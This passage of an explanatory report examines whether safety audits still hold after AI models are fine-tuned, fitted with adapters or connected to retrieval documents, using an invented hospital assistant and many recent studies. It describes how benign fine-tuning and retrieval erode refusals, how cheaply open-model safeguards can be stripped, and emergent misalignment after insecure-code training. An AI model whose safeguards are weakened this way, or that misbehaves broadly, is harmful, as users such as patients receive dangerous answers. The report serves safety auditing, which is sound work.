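# Auditing AI systems that are repeatedly changed after release: who is responsible, and when a new audit is due

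## Who changes a released AI system, and how

A safety audit of an artificial intelligence (AI) system is a structured check of the system's behaviour against stated safety requirements. An outside party may carry it out, or the responsible company may do so under set rules. Audits tend to take place around release, but development usually continues afterwards. Other companies train the model further on their own data, attach extra parameters to it, or connect it to documents that the auditors never saw. Any of these changes can alter behaviour that the audit covered, and the company that built the model may not know they were made.

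The *original developer* is the organisation that trained and first released the model. A *modifier* is any other party that changes the released model or the system built on it. A *deployer* is an organisation that uses the system in its own work. A hospital that installs an AI assistant is a deployer, and if it rewrites the assistant's instructions, it is also a modifier. The EU AI Act also uses the term *provider* for the party that bears the main legal duties.

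### Models and systems

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, together with a specification of the calculations that use them. During training, a program repeatedly runs the model on examples, measures the error in its output, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce that error. After training, the parameters usually stay fixed. A trained language model takes in text and calculates probabilities for the text that should follow. It cannot receive a user's question or display a reply on its own, so it has to be part of a system, which also includes an interface, standing instructions, filters, and any documents and software tools the builder connects.

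Regulators have not drawn the line between model and system consistently. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, searched 896 academic papers and more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents, and found 83 definitions of an AI system or a related term but only 43 of an AI model. They propose that a component of the system belongs to the model if it consists of trained parameters. They also count the architecture, the exact layout of the calculations, because the parameters are useless without it. The model therefore includes the weights and any adapter, a small set of added parameters that works only together with the original ones. Standing instructions, the setting that governs how random the output is, and a searchable collection of documents are not trained parameters, so they belong to the system around the model.

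Sun and colleagues answer only "maybe" to whether a filter is part of the model. A filter built from a small neural network has trained parameters, while a list of forbidden words does not. They treat trained parts as a single model when the parts can produce an output only together. By that rule, a trained filter that can run alone looks more like a second model inside the same system.

Sun and colleagues point out that a model can pass a rigorous assessment and still behave differently in a product, where other components surround it. In one of their cases, a court convicted the developers of AlienChat, a Chinese application, of producing obscene material. The court blamed them rather than the developer of the underlying model, because components of the application had led the model to produce the material. The title of a safety document doesn't reliably show whether the model or the product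 was tested. OpenAI published a "model card" for GPT-3 and switched to "system card" from GPT-4 onward, while Google DeepMind's "model card" for Gemini 3 Pro covers safety filters that belong to the product. The difference matters to a company that downloads weights, because filters that ran during the developer's tests may not come with the file.

### What an audit establishes

Auditors start from requirements, for instance that the system must not reveal personal data or recommend a dangerous dose. They assemble test inputs, run the system and count the outputs that break a requirement. Some audits also examine training records, security and management, but the behavioural part comes down to estimating a failure rate:

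*r*(θ, *c*, *D*)

θ stands for the model's parameters, *c* for everything the system adds around them, and *D* for the mix of inputs people will send in the intended use. If the system has no failures on 1,000 test inputs drawn independently from *D*, the auditors can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate *r* is below about 0.3 per cent.

That confidence applies only to one θ, one *c* and one *D*. Further training changes θ, a new document collection changes *c*, and moving a general assistant onto a hospital ward changes *D*, even if the software stays the same. The old estimate may well stay close to the truth after any of these changes, but the earlier tests no longer show that it does, so someone has to argue that it still holds or test again.

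An audit covers one version of a system, used for one purpose. The *audited baseline* is the exact version, purpose and measured behaviour that the last full audit covered. Its record has to identify the parameter file; the instructions, filters and documents in place during the tests; and the test inputs with their scores. Without these, nobody can tell what has changed since the audit or rerun the tests to compare results.

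Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) observe in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* that a system built for a single task, such as credit scoring, gives evaluators an obvious target, a bounded set of inputs and results that others can reproduce. Evaluators of general-purpose models lack these advantages. They instead measure broad abilities, typically with multiple-choice or yes-or-no questions, and Wang and colleagues call the relationship between such abilities and performance on specific real-world tasks "often quite tenuous". The original developer's audit of a general-purpose model is therefore limited evidence about a ward assistant built on it, even before a modifier changes any parameters.

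### How each kind of change works

**Fine-tuning** is further training of an existing model on new data. A modifier collects examples of inputs with the outputs it wants, then repeatedly measures the model's error on them and adjusts its parameters, as in the original training. Because the same parameters serve every task, fine-tuning can also change the model's behaviour, including its safety behaviour, on inputs very different from the new examples. A modifier can fine-tune a model without knowing how the original developer built it, and without the developer knowing that fine-tuning is taking place or why, as Wang and colleagues note.

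**Adapters** leave the original parameters fixed and add a small number of new ones. In low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common method, a layer's table of numbers *W* is replaced in the calculation by *W* + *BA*, where *B* and *A* are two much thinner tables and are the only ones changed by training. A *W* with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds about 16.8 million numbers. An adapter of rank 8 (*B* has eight columns and *A* eight rows) adds 65,536, or roughly 0.4 per cent. An adapter is a separate file, so a vendor can distribute it without the model and a user can swap it for another in minutes. The file's small size does not indicate how much the model's behaviour changes, because *BA* is used in the calculation for nearly every input.

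**Retrieval content** consists of documents that the system searches before the model produces an answer. Software splits the documents into passages and indexes them. When the system receives a question, the software finds the best-matching passages and adds them to the model's input with the question. Replacing a document can change the system's answers overnight without changing any of the model's parameters.

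**Prompts, tools and filters** make up most of the rest of the system. The system prompt is a set of standing instructions sent with every question. Tools are functions that the model's output can trigger, such as looking up a laboratory result or placing an order. Adding a tool can allow an error in the model's text to cause a mistaken action. Filters block or rewrite text on its way in or out.

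Some common changes don't fit neatly under any of these headings. Quantisation rounds a model's parameters to fewer digits so that the model can run on cheaper hardware. It involves no new data or purpose, but it changes almost every parameter. Merging combines the parameters of several models into a new model that has not been audited, even if the original models were.

Who can change a model after release depends largely on how the original developer released it. Some developers publish the weights for download, while others keep them on their own servers and sell access through an interface.

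| Change | With downloadable weights | Through a paid interface |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Anyone with the file and enough computing power | The customer supplies examples and the developer runs the training, if it offers the service |
| Adapter | Anyone, including a vendor with no link to the developer | Usually only the company that runs the servers |
| Retrieval content | Whoever runs the system | The customer |
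| Prompts and tools | Whoever runs the system | The customer, within the developer's limits |
| Filters | Whoever runs the system, who can also remove them | The developer controls its own; the customer can add more |

A developer that sells access to its model can inspect training data, test the fine-tuned version and withdraw it. It can also update the underlying model, which changes a customer's system without any action by the customer. Once the weights are public, the developer can't control how others change the model and usually doesn't know what they have changed. In an extreme example, the chairs of two US House committees write in a joint report (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026) that a user can strip the safeguards from the newest open model of the Chinese company Zhipu for a few thousand dollars in computing.

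### The hospital's assistant

An invented case shows how such changes accumulate. A developer releases a general-purpose language model with downloadable weights after an audit finds that it seldom gives dangerous advice to the public. A health-software firm fine-tunes the model on clinicians' questions and approved answers to make an assistant for ward staff. The firm then attaches a vendor's adapter that makes the assistant write in the abbreviated style of hospital notes. A hospital buys the product and connects it to the hospital's own treatment guidelines and drug protocols so that the answers reflect local practice. Nine months later, the hospital pharmacy issues new protocols, and the IT staff replace the old files.

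Nobody audits the resulting system, though each party has done some checking or has a reason to think none was necessary. The developer tested what it released. The firm measured the accuracy of its fine-tuned version on clinical questions but did not repeat the developer's safety tests. The vendor tried its adapter on the developer's original model but not on the firm's version. The hospital's staff believe they changed no software and only kept its documents up to date. When a nurse asks about a dose, the answer comes from a combination of parameters, style and documents that no one has examined as a whole, in a setting the one audit did not cover.

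### How common such chains are

The House chairs' report, published in November 2026, concerns American companies that build on Chinese models with downloadable weights. Its examples are Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the owner of the coding tool Cursor, and the companies use the models for tasks including customer assistance and coding, according to Smalley's *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (2026). According to a summary of the report, Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), a fine-tuned model at Airbnb summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day, and neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer or kept a commercial agreement with one. Without a contract, a company that modifies a model and the model's original developer have no ready channel for passing on audit results or warnings.

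The chairs are mainly worried about Chinese influence and national security, but the tracing problem they describe applies to downloadable models from any country. Such a model can be "downloaded once, adapted, renamed, and passed into other products" without any disclosure of its origin. Anysphere released its model Composer 2 and only later disclosed that it had built it on Kimi, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, as Semafor reported in *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI*. A single company can also adapt a model in several steps. Thomson Reuters adapted an open model from Alibaba to make a system called Snowdon, then based its model Thomson-1 on Snowdon, Fortune (2026) reported.

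Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, now hosts more than 3 million public models. Over 170,000 models derive from Alibaba's Qwen family, according to *Hugging Face最新报告* by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026). Fortune's *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (2026) reported in August that Alibaba's own count was already above 300,000. Different counting rules probably explain much of the gap. In March, Hugging Face (2026) counted 113,000 derived models, or over 200,000 when it included every model with a Qwen tag.

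Few of these models matter much individually. By the end of July, 85.6 per cent of the models on the site had fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, and 1.5 per cent accounted for 99.2 per cent of all downloads, the Chinese business site 华尔街见闻 reported in *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*. If every derivative had to be audited, most of the audits would be of abandoned experiments. But downloads are an imperfect guide to how many people a model affects, because a company can serve millions of customers from one copy, and a private fine-tuned version like Airbnb's need not appear on a public site.

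*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) traced relationships among about 9,700 organisations in public documents. Many of these organisations supply chips, money or data and never modify a model. But the paper's general point, that responsibility for a system fragments when many organisations jointly produce and deploy it, fits the hospital closely.

For the hospital and its suppliers, this leaves three questions:

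- Does the developer's audit still hold for the assistant on the ward, in whole or in part?
- Which change, or which accumulation of small changes, makes a new audit due?
- Who must carry out that audit and pay for it: the developer, the health-software firm, the adapter vendor or the hospital?

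## Whether a safety audit survives fine-tuning

In the hospital example, the developer audited one model and the health-software firm sold another. The case for testing the firm's model afresh has four steps:

1. The audit measured the safety of version A.
2. Fine-tuning turned version A into version B.
3. Nobody can predict B's safety from A's.
4. The audit of A is therefore not sufficient evidence about B.

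The first two steps are hard to dispute. The conclusion depends on step 3, which is an empirical claim. Taken literally, step 3 is too strong. Versions A and B share most of what they learned, so A's results must provide some information about B.

The conclusion needs less than that. Suppose a safety requirement allows a failure rate of at most *L*, and the audit showed that A's rate is no higher than *u*. The firm can rely on the audit if it can show, without testing B, that fine-tuning raised the rate by no more than some amount δ, and that

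*u* + δ ≤ *L*

With a limit of 1 per cent and an audit result of 0.3 per cent, δ can be at most 0.7 percentage points. On this weaker reading, step 3 is only the claim that nobody can promise in advance that δ will be that small. A firm might try to promise it on the grounds that its training data were harmless, that similar models turned out well, that B still does its job accurately, or that the change was small. There is now experimental evidence on each of these grounds.

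### Harmless training data

Xiangyu Qi and co-authors first showed that harmless training data can weaken a model's safeguards, in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023). They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI sold as a service, and Llama-2-7b-Chat, which Meta offered for download, on ordinary instructions with helpful answers. Both models then gave more harmful answers on average than before. Safeguards against malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning weakened more consistently than the rest. A later policy brief, *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-tuning* (Henderson, Qi and colleagues, 2024), warned that no existing safeguard could guarantee against harmful customisation, either for downloadable models or for those that customers can fine-tune only through the developer's own service.

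Business data can have the same effect. In *The Hidden Costs of Domain Fine-Tuning*, researchers fine-tuned open chat models on 5,000 pairs of real messages from a booking-support service. Before fine-tuning, the models gave a strong refusal to 42.6 per cent of unsafe requests on average. Afterwards the figure fell to single digits, and it fell most when the messages still contained customers' personal data.

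Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, examined how stable such findings are. They fine-tuned two small models, one from Meta's Llama family and one from the French company Mistral, on two public collections of general instructions, leaving out any that touched on safety. They repeated each run five times, changing only the random seed, a number that fixes the chance elements of training. After each of five passes through the data, they gave the model 440 unsafe requests from SORRY-Bench, a public test set, and counted how many it fulfilled.

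Every combination of model and data scored well above the original model, but the size of the increase was much less consistent. In the most extreme case, the same Llama model with the same data and settings fulfilled either 73 or 82 per cent of the requests, depending on the seed, a gap of about 40 requests out of 440. Even repeating the test on a single unchanged model changed the score. A firm that trains once and tests once therefore has only a rough estimate, and a difference of a few points between two versions may be due to chance.

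Fraser and colleagues also trained the Llama model on its own answers to the training questions, which did far less damage than training it on answers written by people. The fine-tuning process itself therefore seems to matter less than how much the new examples differ from what the model would have written. This gives little reassurance to the health-software firm, which collected clinicians' answers because the original model did not write like a clinician.

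### Similar models as a guide

The firm might instead look at what happened to comparable models. *A Unified Faithful Library for Auditing and Repairing Safety Drift* (Seth, Sadhu and colleagues, 2026) presents SafeTune, a software library for measuring how much fine-tuning weakens a model's refusals and for repairing them. The researchers trained adapters for each of four models, using one pass through various kinds of harmless data, and averaged the refusal rates on seven benchmarks (fixed public sets of test inputs). Of the 16 fine-tuned models, 15 refused less often than the original. The table gives the change in percentage points.

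| Original model and its refusal rate | Maths | Code | General instructions | Medical | Legal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, 80.3% | −2.8 | −29.2 | −39.9 | −23.8 | −28.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, 78.1% | −5.6 | −64.5 | −44.2 | −15.7 | −35.9 |
| Gemma-3-4B, 70.1% | 0.0 | −22.9 | −26.4 | not run | not run |
| Qwen3-4B, 65.5% | −4.6 | −0.3 | −31.1 | not run | not run |

The results show some regularities, which is one reason to reject the literal reading of step 3. Maths data did little harm to any of the four models, and general instructions did a lot of harm to all of them. But training on code left Qwen's refusals almost intact and nearly wiped out those of the smaller Llama. A firm that had seen only the Qwen result would have badly underestimated the damage to Llama. Fraser and colleagues also cite earlier work in which grade-school maths problems compromised an older Llama model,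 so the pattern for maths may not hold for other models either.

Seth and colleagues ran each combination once, with one seed and one training recipe. Given the variation that Fraser and colleagues measured, the difference between 2.8 and 5.6 points could be due to chance, but the difference between 0.3 and 64.5 is too large for that variation to explain. A more serious limitation is that the refusal average does not distinguish a model that refuses dangerous requests from one that refuses nearly everything, and a fall in refusals does not mean that the model has learned anything dangerous.

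For the hospital, the closest comparison is with other medical models, and it is uncertain whether medical training makes these more or less safe. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compares 14 medical models with their general-purpose counterparts. Seven of the medical models violated safety requirements less often than their counterparts and seven did not, and the average difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.451). Individual pairs moved in both directions, so the average does not show that medical training leaves safety unchanged. The UltraMedical models were consistently safer than their counterparts, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and the Aloe models were less safe. Google's MedGemma was less safe than its counterpart at 4 billion parameters and safer at 27 billion, so a result for one size did not hold for another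 in the same product line.

Most of the benchmarks behind these studies consist of requests that a model should refuse, such as requests for instructions for a crime. But when a nurse asks about a dose, the system should answer, and answer correctly. *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026) is closer to clinical use. It compares Qwen3-8B with a version fine-tuned on medical text, using measures such as how well the model copes with contradictory information and whether it treats demographic groups alike. The medical version did worse on all six measures. Because the study compares only one pair of models, it shows that medical fine-tuning can damage clinical safety, but not how often it does.

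*Safety Drift After Fine-Tuning* (Khan, Winecoff and colleagues, 2026), the broadest survey, reached a similar conclusion. It analysed 100 models, including widely deployed medical and legal fine-tunes and others that the researchers adapted under controlled conditions, and found "large, heterogeneous, and often contradictory changes in measured safety". Many models improved on some tests and got worse on others. Seth and colleagues found that, after medical training, the larger Llama model refused 79.5 per cent of the harmful requests in one benchmark, HarmBench, but only 22.1 per cent of those in another, AdvBench. Two auditors who each used one of these benchmarks would have reached opposite conclusions about the same model.

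Step 3 is harder when tests contradict each other, because B's safety is then not a single quantity. An audit of A is a list of results, and some may carry over to B while others do not. The firm can't tell which ones will without running the tests on B.

### Accuracy at the task

If damage to safety always came with damage to ability, the health-software firm's own accuracy tests would have served as a warning.

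A safety audit often doesn't survive fine-tuning. In one of their case studies, Seth and colleagues fine-tuned a small Llama model on 8,000 consultations between patients and doctors. Its score on medical exam questions fell only slightly, from 52.5 to 50.6 per cent, but its refusal rate on HarmBench fell from 87.0 to 57.5 per cent, and it began to answer questions such as how to synthesise illegal substances. A firm that checked only the exam score would have missed the drop in refusals.

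The best evidence against assuming that fine-tuning always harms safety comes from *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026), which is also the most careful attempt to measure safety and capability together. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues object that earlier experimenters chose training settings more or less arbitrarily, whereas a real business keeps the version that does its task best. They fine-tuned four models, mostly on tasks with checkable answers, and tracked accuracy and safety over five training passes, testing safety with 1,840 unsafe questions. Harmful answers generally increased in the first two passes and then declined. By the last pass, when accuracy was usually highest, the two 8-billion-parameter models were about as safe as the originals and Qwen3-4B was safer. Only the smallest model was worse on average. A researcher who stopped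 after one pass, as Seth and colleagues did, might have found these models less safe than they later became.

Vishnubhotla and colleagues also found that some of the apparent harm came from faulty measurement. Models that had learned to answer school science questions with a single letter, or reading questions with yes or no, tended to answer dangerous questions the same way. Researchers usually have another AI model, known as a judge or guard, score such answers. The judge in this case, Meta's Llama Guard, marked many of the single-letter answers as unsafe. Those answers are useless to a criminal, so the score recorded a loss of ability as a loss of safety. When the answers were fluent, scores also depended on which judge was used, because one measured harmful content and another measured any failure to refuse.

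This objection matters more the more fine-tuning has damaged the model's language. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that two judges agreed on 98.7 per cent of 32,256 answers to harmful requests, from seven chat models and 105 adapter-based fine-tunes. Agreement fell to 93.3 per cent for models with all their parameters retrained, which wrote less fluently. Two judges can make the same mistake, so agreement doesn't prove accuracy. Still, the figures suggest that judges disagree mostly over damaged prose, and that nonsense cannot explain most of the lost refusals in models that still write well.

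### Languages and topics that nobody trained on

Several experiments show that a firm would miss safety problems if it tested a fine-tuned model only on the languages and topics in the training data.

In *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,000 harmless questions and answers with an AI model's help and translated them into eight languages. They fine-tuned six small models on each version and evaluated 357 models in total, including the originals and repeated runs. They gave each model the 440 SORRY-Bench requests in both English and its fine-tuning language.

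Training Google's Gemma-3-4B in English barely changed how many unsafe requests it fulfilled in English, and training it in the other languages generally lowered that number. But after training in Portuguese, it fulfilled four times as many unsafe requests in Portuguese as the original model had, an increase that an English-only check would have missed. Other models behaved differently. The smallest Qwen model fulfilled fewer unsafe requests after most of the training runs, but it also became less willing to answer harmless ones, so it may have deteriorated rather than become safer.

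Two features of the design may have inflated the changes. Hawkins and colleagues trained with unusually strong adjustments, though they still found drift in a set of gentler runs. They also machine-translated the non-English answers into English before a judge scored them. The scores might reflect the translation or a fine-tuned model's altered style as well as harm.

Nikkumbh, Kang and Pham (2026), in *Lost in Refusal*, tried to measure that error. They fine-tuned Tiny Aya Global, a small multilingual model, on 1,800 harmless examples in English, Korean and Chinese, and repeated the training with three seeds. Their judge flagged 5.2 per cent of the model's Korean answers to attack prompts before fine-tuning and 17.9 per cent after. They detected no change in English. When they left the Korean examples out of the training data, the Korean rate still rose to about 18 per cent. The flagged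 share also rose by 8 to 12 percentage points in Thai, Javanese and Vietnamese, none of which appeared in the training data.

Three native Korean speakers from outside the team then read answers from before and after one of the training runs, without knowing which were which. All three found a rise, with estimates of 6.0, 9.6 and 10.4 points, compared with the judge's 14.1. One author had earlier read other samples and detected no rise. The share of Korean answers to *harmless* prompts that the judge flagged also rose by 5.5 points after fine-tuning, which suggests that its flags partly reflected a change in how the model wrote. On a second model, IBM's Granite, the judge's count doubled, but only two of four readers detected a rise.

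Nikkumbh and colleagues conclude that the judge detects real damage but overstates it. Even the lowest of the three outside estimates, six percentage points, is large for the hospital's purposes. It is more than eight times the 0.7 that the firm could tolerate in the earlier example.

The effect of fine-tuning on safety can vary by topic as well as by language. In another case study, Seth and colleagues fine-tuned a credit-risk assistant on 1,035 loan decisions. Its refusal rate on general harmful requests fell only from 91.5 to 87.5 per cent. On test prompts that invited unlawful discrimination, the original model refused only 8 per cent and gave reasons based on attributes such as sex or religion in 67 per cent of its answers. After fine-tuning, it refused none and gave such reasons in 96 per cent of its answers. A general-purpose audit would have missed both the original weakness and the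 decline.

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow task can make it misbehave on unrelated ones, a surprising effect called *emergent misalignment*. In 2025 Jan Betley and co-authors fine-tuned a language model to write computer code with security flaws. According to Fraser and colleagues, the model then misbehaved on many questions that had nothing to do with code. The effect did not appear when the training examples included requests that openly asked for insecure code, although the code was just as bad. The model seems to have learned from the context of the examples as well as their content, and a person who inspected only the answers could not have told the two data sets apart.

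This experiment applies more narrowly to step 3 than the others do, because its training data were bad. The health-software firm uses answers that clinicians have approved, and the insecure-code result does not suggest that good answers make a model malicious. The result matters if the firm's data contain a fault that nobody noticed, because the firm might reasonably expect such a fault to cause errors on the same subject and would have no reason to look for problems elsewhere.

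### The size of the change

The firm's last reason is that it changed the model only slightly. Nikkumbh and colleagues tested a version of this idea by measuring how far fine-tuning had moved the numbers in each part of the network, then making two random changes of the same size to the original model. If the size of the change were what damaged safety, the random changes should have done similar damage.

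The share of flagged Korean answers moved by +0.3 points under one random change to the parameters and −0.3 points under the other, and neither difference was distinguishable from zero. The fine-tune's own change had raised the share by 14.1 points. The increase therefore depended on the direction in which the parameters moved.

Geometry helps explain this. A model's parameters define a space with one dimension per parameter. In a space of *d* dimensions, a random step typically has only about 1/√*d* of its length along any one direction chosen beforehand, or one part in a thousand for a million dimensions. If refusals depend on a few particular directions, a random step will almost always move the model very little along them, while training pushes it consistently along whichever directions reduce its error on the new examples. Seth and colleagues describe a similar account, in which safety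 behaviour sits in a small subspace that ordinary training overwrites. They note that this account is contested, since other researchers have found that changes to safety and to ability do not separate so cleanly.

Nikkumbh and colleagues ran the random-change test as an exploratory analysis, outside the main plan they had registered in advance. It used two random changes, one training run, one small model and one judge. It shows that the size of the change alone did not explain the damage in that model, but size may still matter. When the researchers applied the fine-tune's own change at a quarter of full strength, flagged Korean answers rose by 4.0 points with no detectable loss of quality on ordinary tasks, though the rise was no longer clear once they allowed for the judge's reaction to harmless prompts.

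A small change in a damaging direction can do more harm than a large one in a neutral direction, so the firm can't calculate δ from how far the model's parameters moved. Legal tests that measure a modification by its training compute have a similar problem.

### Repairs

A modifier that finds damage can try to undo it. Nikkumbh and colleagues collected 47 of the original model's own refusals and mixed five copies of each into the training data. In two of the runs, this held the rate of flagged Korean answers to 6.2 per cent, close to the original 5.2. But the model also refused about 15 per cent of harmless English requests that sounded dangerous, up from 9.6 per cent. No person read the repaired model's answers, so part of the improvement may reflect the judge's bias toward explicit refusals.

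Seth and colleagues repaired their clinical assistant by adjusting its parameters after training. Their best method took a few seconds and raised HarmBench refusals from 57.5 to 72.0 per cent, still well below the original 87.0, while preserving the medical exam score. A cruder method, applied at full strength, cut refusals to 13.5 per cent and the exam score to 20.7. Because a repair also changes the parameters and can go wrong, the audit of A does not cover the resulting version, C, which needs testing as much as B did.

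### How much weight step 3 can bear

Step 3 holds in its weaker form for the kinds of model these researchers tested. None of the firm's four grounds yields a dependable limit on δ. The measured changes range from slight improvements to losses of more than 60 points. The result for a given model depends on the original model, the data, the training settings and even the seed, which interact in ways nobody can yet predict. A developer that fine-tunes thousands of customers' models and tests them all could eventually learn which combinations are reliably harmless. But its predictions would rest on tests of many versions of B, so the audit of A alone would still not be enough.

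The evidence is thinner for large models. Most of the experiments used models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, which are popular because they are cheap to fine-tune, and most used single direct requests rather than long conversations. A company that fine-tunes a much larger model can fairly say that its case is untested, but then it has no basis for claiming a small δ, since the burden in step 4 falls on whoever wants to rely on the old audit.

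The unreliability of judges and benchmarks weakens the argument less than it may seem to. It does explain some of the apparent unpredictability, but the developer's audit of A probably relied on similar judges and benchmarks. A firm therefore can't dismiss a bad score for B as weak evidence while treating A's score as good evidence. The better response is to run both versions through the same tests several times, include some harmless prompts, and have people read some of the answers without knowing which version wrote them.

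That comparison needs A's results as a baseline, so the old audit is still useful even where it is no longer conclusive. Step 4 also does not imply that B is unsafe, and several of the fine-tuned models in these studies were as safe as their originals or safer.

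## Added parameters and new retrieval content

The case for retesting a fine-tuned model rested on the fact that training had changed its parameters. In the hospital example, the adapter vendor and the hospital changed none of the parameters they received. Either could defend an earlier audit with a simpler argument:

1. The audit showed that the model was safe.
2. The model's file is identical, number for number, to the one the auditors tested.
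3. The audit therefore still holds.

Anyone can confirm step 2 by comparing the files, but step 1 is wrong. The auditors measured a failure rate *r*(θ, *c*, *D*), which depends on the parameters θ and also on everything the system puts around them, *c*. Even if θ is the same, *c* may have changed.

With adapters, the argument also gives inconsistent results. As Hu, Shen and colleagues explained in *LoRA* (2021), a company can keep an adapter's tables *B* and *A* in a separate file and add their effect while the model runs, or it can work out *W* + *BA* once and save the result as ordinary parameters. Apart from rounding, both versions give the same answers. On the argument above, the first keeps its audit and the second loses it, though no user could tell them apart. (Whether the law counts either as a significant change is a separate matter.)

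Documents never become parameters, so retrieval needs a different reply, which depends on how the system uses them.

### How a document reaches the model

Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Trustworthy Retrieval Augmented Generation for Large Language Models*, describe the usual sequence. Applied to the pharmacy's new protocols, it runs as follows:

1. Software extracts the text of each protocol and splits it into short passages.
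2. A separate trained network converts each passage into a vector, a list of numbers. Passages on similar subjects get similar lists, and a database stores them.
3. When a nurse asks a question, the software converts the question in the same way and fetches the passages with the closest vectors.
4. The software pastes those passages into a template, together with an instruction and the question.
5. The model calculates its answer from the whole of that text.

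The last two steps amount to

answer = *G*(*i* ⊕ *D*ₖ ⊕ *q*)

where *G* is the model, *i* the instruction, *D*ₖ the *k* passages, *q* the question, and ⊕ means joining text together. Without retrieval the answer is *G*(*i*′ ⊕ *q*). Retrieval therefore usually changes the instruction as well as adding passages, for example by telling the model to answer only from the documents. The passages also depend on settings that no document shows, such as their length, the value of *k* and the network that makes the vectors. If the hospital's IT staff change one of these, the model can receive different text from the same protocols.

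The added text can matter more than what the model learned in training. In *RAGStress* (2026), a clean collection of documents raised the accuracy of a model with 8 billion parameters from 42.3 to 98.6 per cent. A system that depends this much on its documents is also exposed to their errors.

### Safe documents and unsafe answers

In *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, An, Zhang and Dredze (2025) tested whether retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) makes models safer, as a hospital might expect when its assistant answers from documents that staff have vetted. They asked each of eleven models 5,592 harmful questions, first without documents and then with the five best-matching paragraphs from English Wikipedia. Another AI model judged the answers.

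Eight of the eleven models behaved markedly differently with the documents, and unsafe answers rose sharply. Llama-3-8B's rate of unsafe answers rose from 0.3 to 9.2 per cent. The audit in the earlier example also measured 0.3 per cent, and the requirement allowed 1 per cent. A model with Llama-3-8B's figures would meet that requirement on its own, but its rate would be about nine times the limit once it was connected to an encyclopaedia.

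Some Wikipedia articles contain dangerous information, for instance about well-known malware, but only 5.3 per cent of the retrieved sets included a passage that two AI judges both considered harmful. The table separates the results by whether the set included such a passage.

| Model | Unsafe answers, no documents | With safe documents only | With an unsafe document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.3% | 7.9% | 31.5% |
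| Llama-3-70B | 1.8% | 6.9% | 34.6% |
| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 11.4% | 38.3% |
| Mistral-V0.3 | 20.5% | 35.0% | 73.9% |
| Gemma-7B | 3.4% | 2.2% | 15.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.8% |

Unsafe documents were the most harmful per question, but they were rare. More than four-fifths of Llama-3-8B's unsafe answers came when the model was given documents that both a vetting committee and an automatic filter might well have approved.

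An and colleagues examined three possible causes and found evidence for each. The first was the model's own safety, as models that were safer alone were mostly safer with retrieval too. The second was the content of the documents, including harmless content. Models sometimes turned harmless information into harmful advice, for example by using a passage about police tracking vehicles to explain how to evade the police. They also added dangerous details from their training, even though they were told to use only the documents. The third was skill at the task. Gemma-7B looked unaffected by retrieval, but this was partly because it often failed to find information in the passages. On harmless questions whose answers were in the passages, it was right only 42.5 per cent of the time and refused 22.2 per cent.

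Yu, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Degradation in AI Agents*, also found that five models, one of which An and colleagues had tested, refused fewer unsafe requests once they could search Wikipedia or the web. Instructions to consider ethics and safety recovered only part of the loss. On its own, Gemma3-4B refused 96 per cent of the prompts in one bias test, compared with 52 per cent with Wikipedia and 63 per cent with Wikipedia and the safety instructions. In a closer study of one Llama model, a single retrieved document was enough to cause most of the fall. Yu and colleagues concluded that the damage was "largely independent of retrieved context itself".

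A more controlled experiment contradicts that conclusion. In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) chose the documents themselves instead of leaving the choice to a search program. For each of 346 harmful questions, they gave five open models a set of passages containing the answer, a set on the same topic without the answer, or a random set of harmless passages. All five models gave the most unsafe answers when the passages contained the answer, and the fewest with random passages. The results with random passages suggest that the mere presence of documents is not enough to weaken a model's safeguards. However, those results make the models look somewhat safer than they are, because the models often declined on the grounds that the documents lacked the information and might still answer if given better documents.

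The results for passages on the same topic are the most relevant to a vetted collection. Unsafe answers from Gemma, Llama and Ministral returned roughly to their level without documents, or below it. Phi-4 stayed slightly above that level, and Qwen-2.5 stayed clearly above it. In one case, Qwen refused a dangerous question when it had no documents. When given passages on the topic, it first stated that they did not contain the answer, then gave one anyway.

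Both studies found that a good safety result without retrieval does not guarantee safety with it, and that even harmless documents can lead some models to give unsafe answers. In An and colleagues' data, safe documents raised the unsafe rate of nine out of eleven models, compared with one or two out of five in the later experiment. The later models may be less easily affected. The earlier study may also have classed too many documents as safe, since it included passages that only one judge had flagged. Retrieval also changed how the models ranked. Of the five later models, Qwen was the third safest without documents but the least safe with passages that contained the answer.

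Most of the models in these experiments are small, and all the large ones are now old. Newer models may not do better. *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 gave harmful responses more often than the older GPT-4 Turbo when users pasted harmful text into an ordinary task. *RAG-Safety-Bench* also leaves out medical advice, because what counts as harmful there depends so heavily on context. The hospital could therefore use it to show that a ward assistant might help a poisoner, but would need another test to find out whether the assistant will give a nurse the wrong dose.

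### Adapters that pass their tests separately

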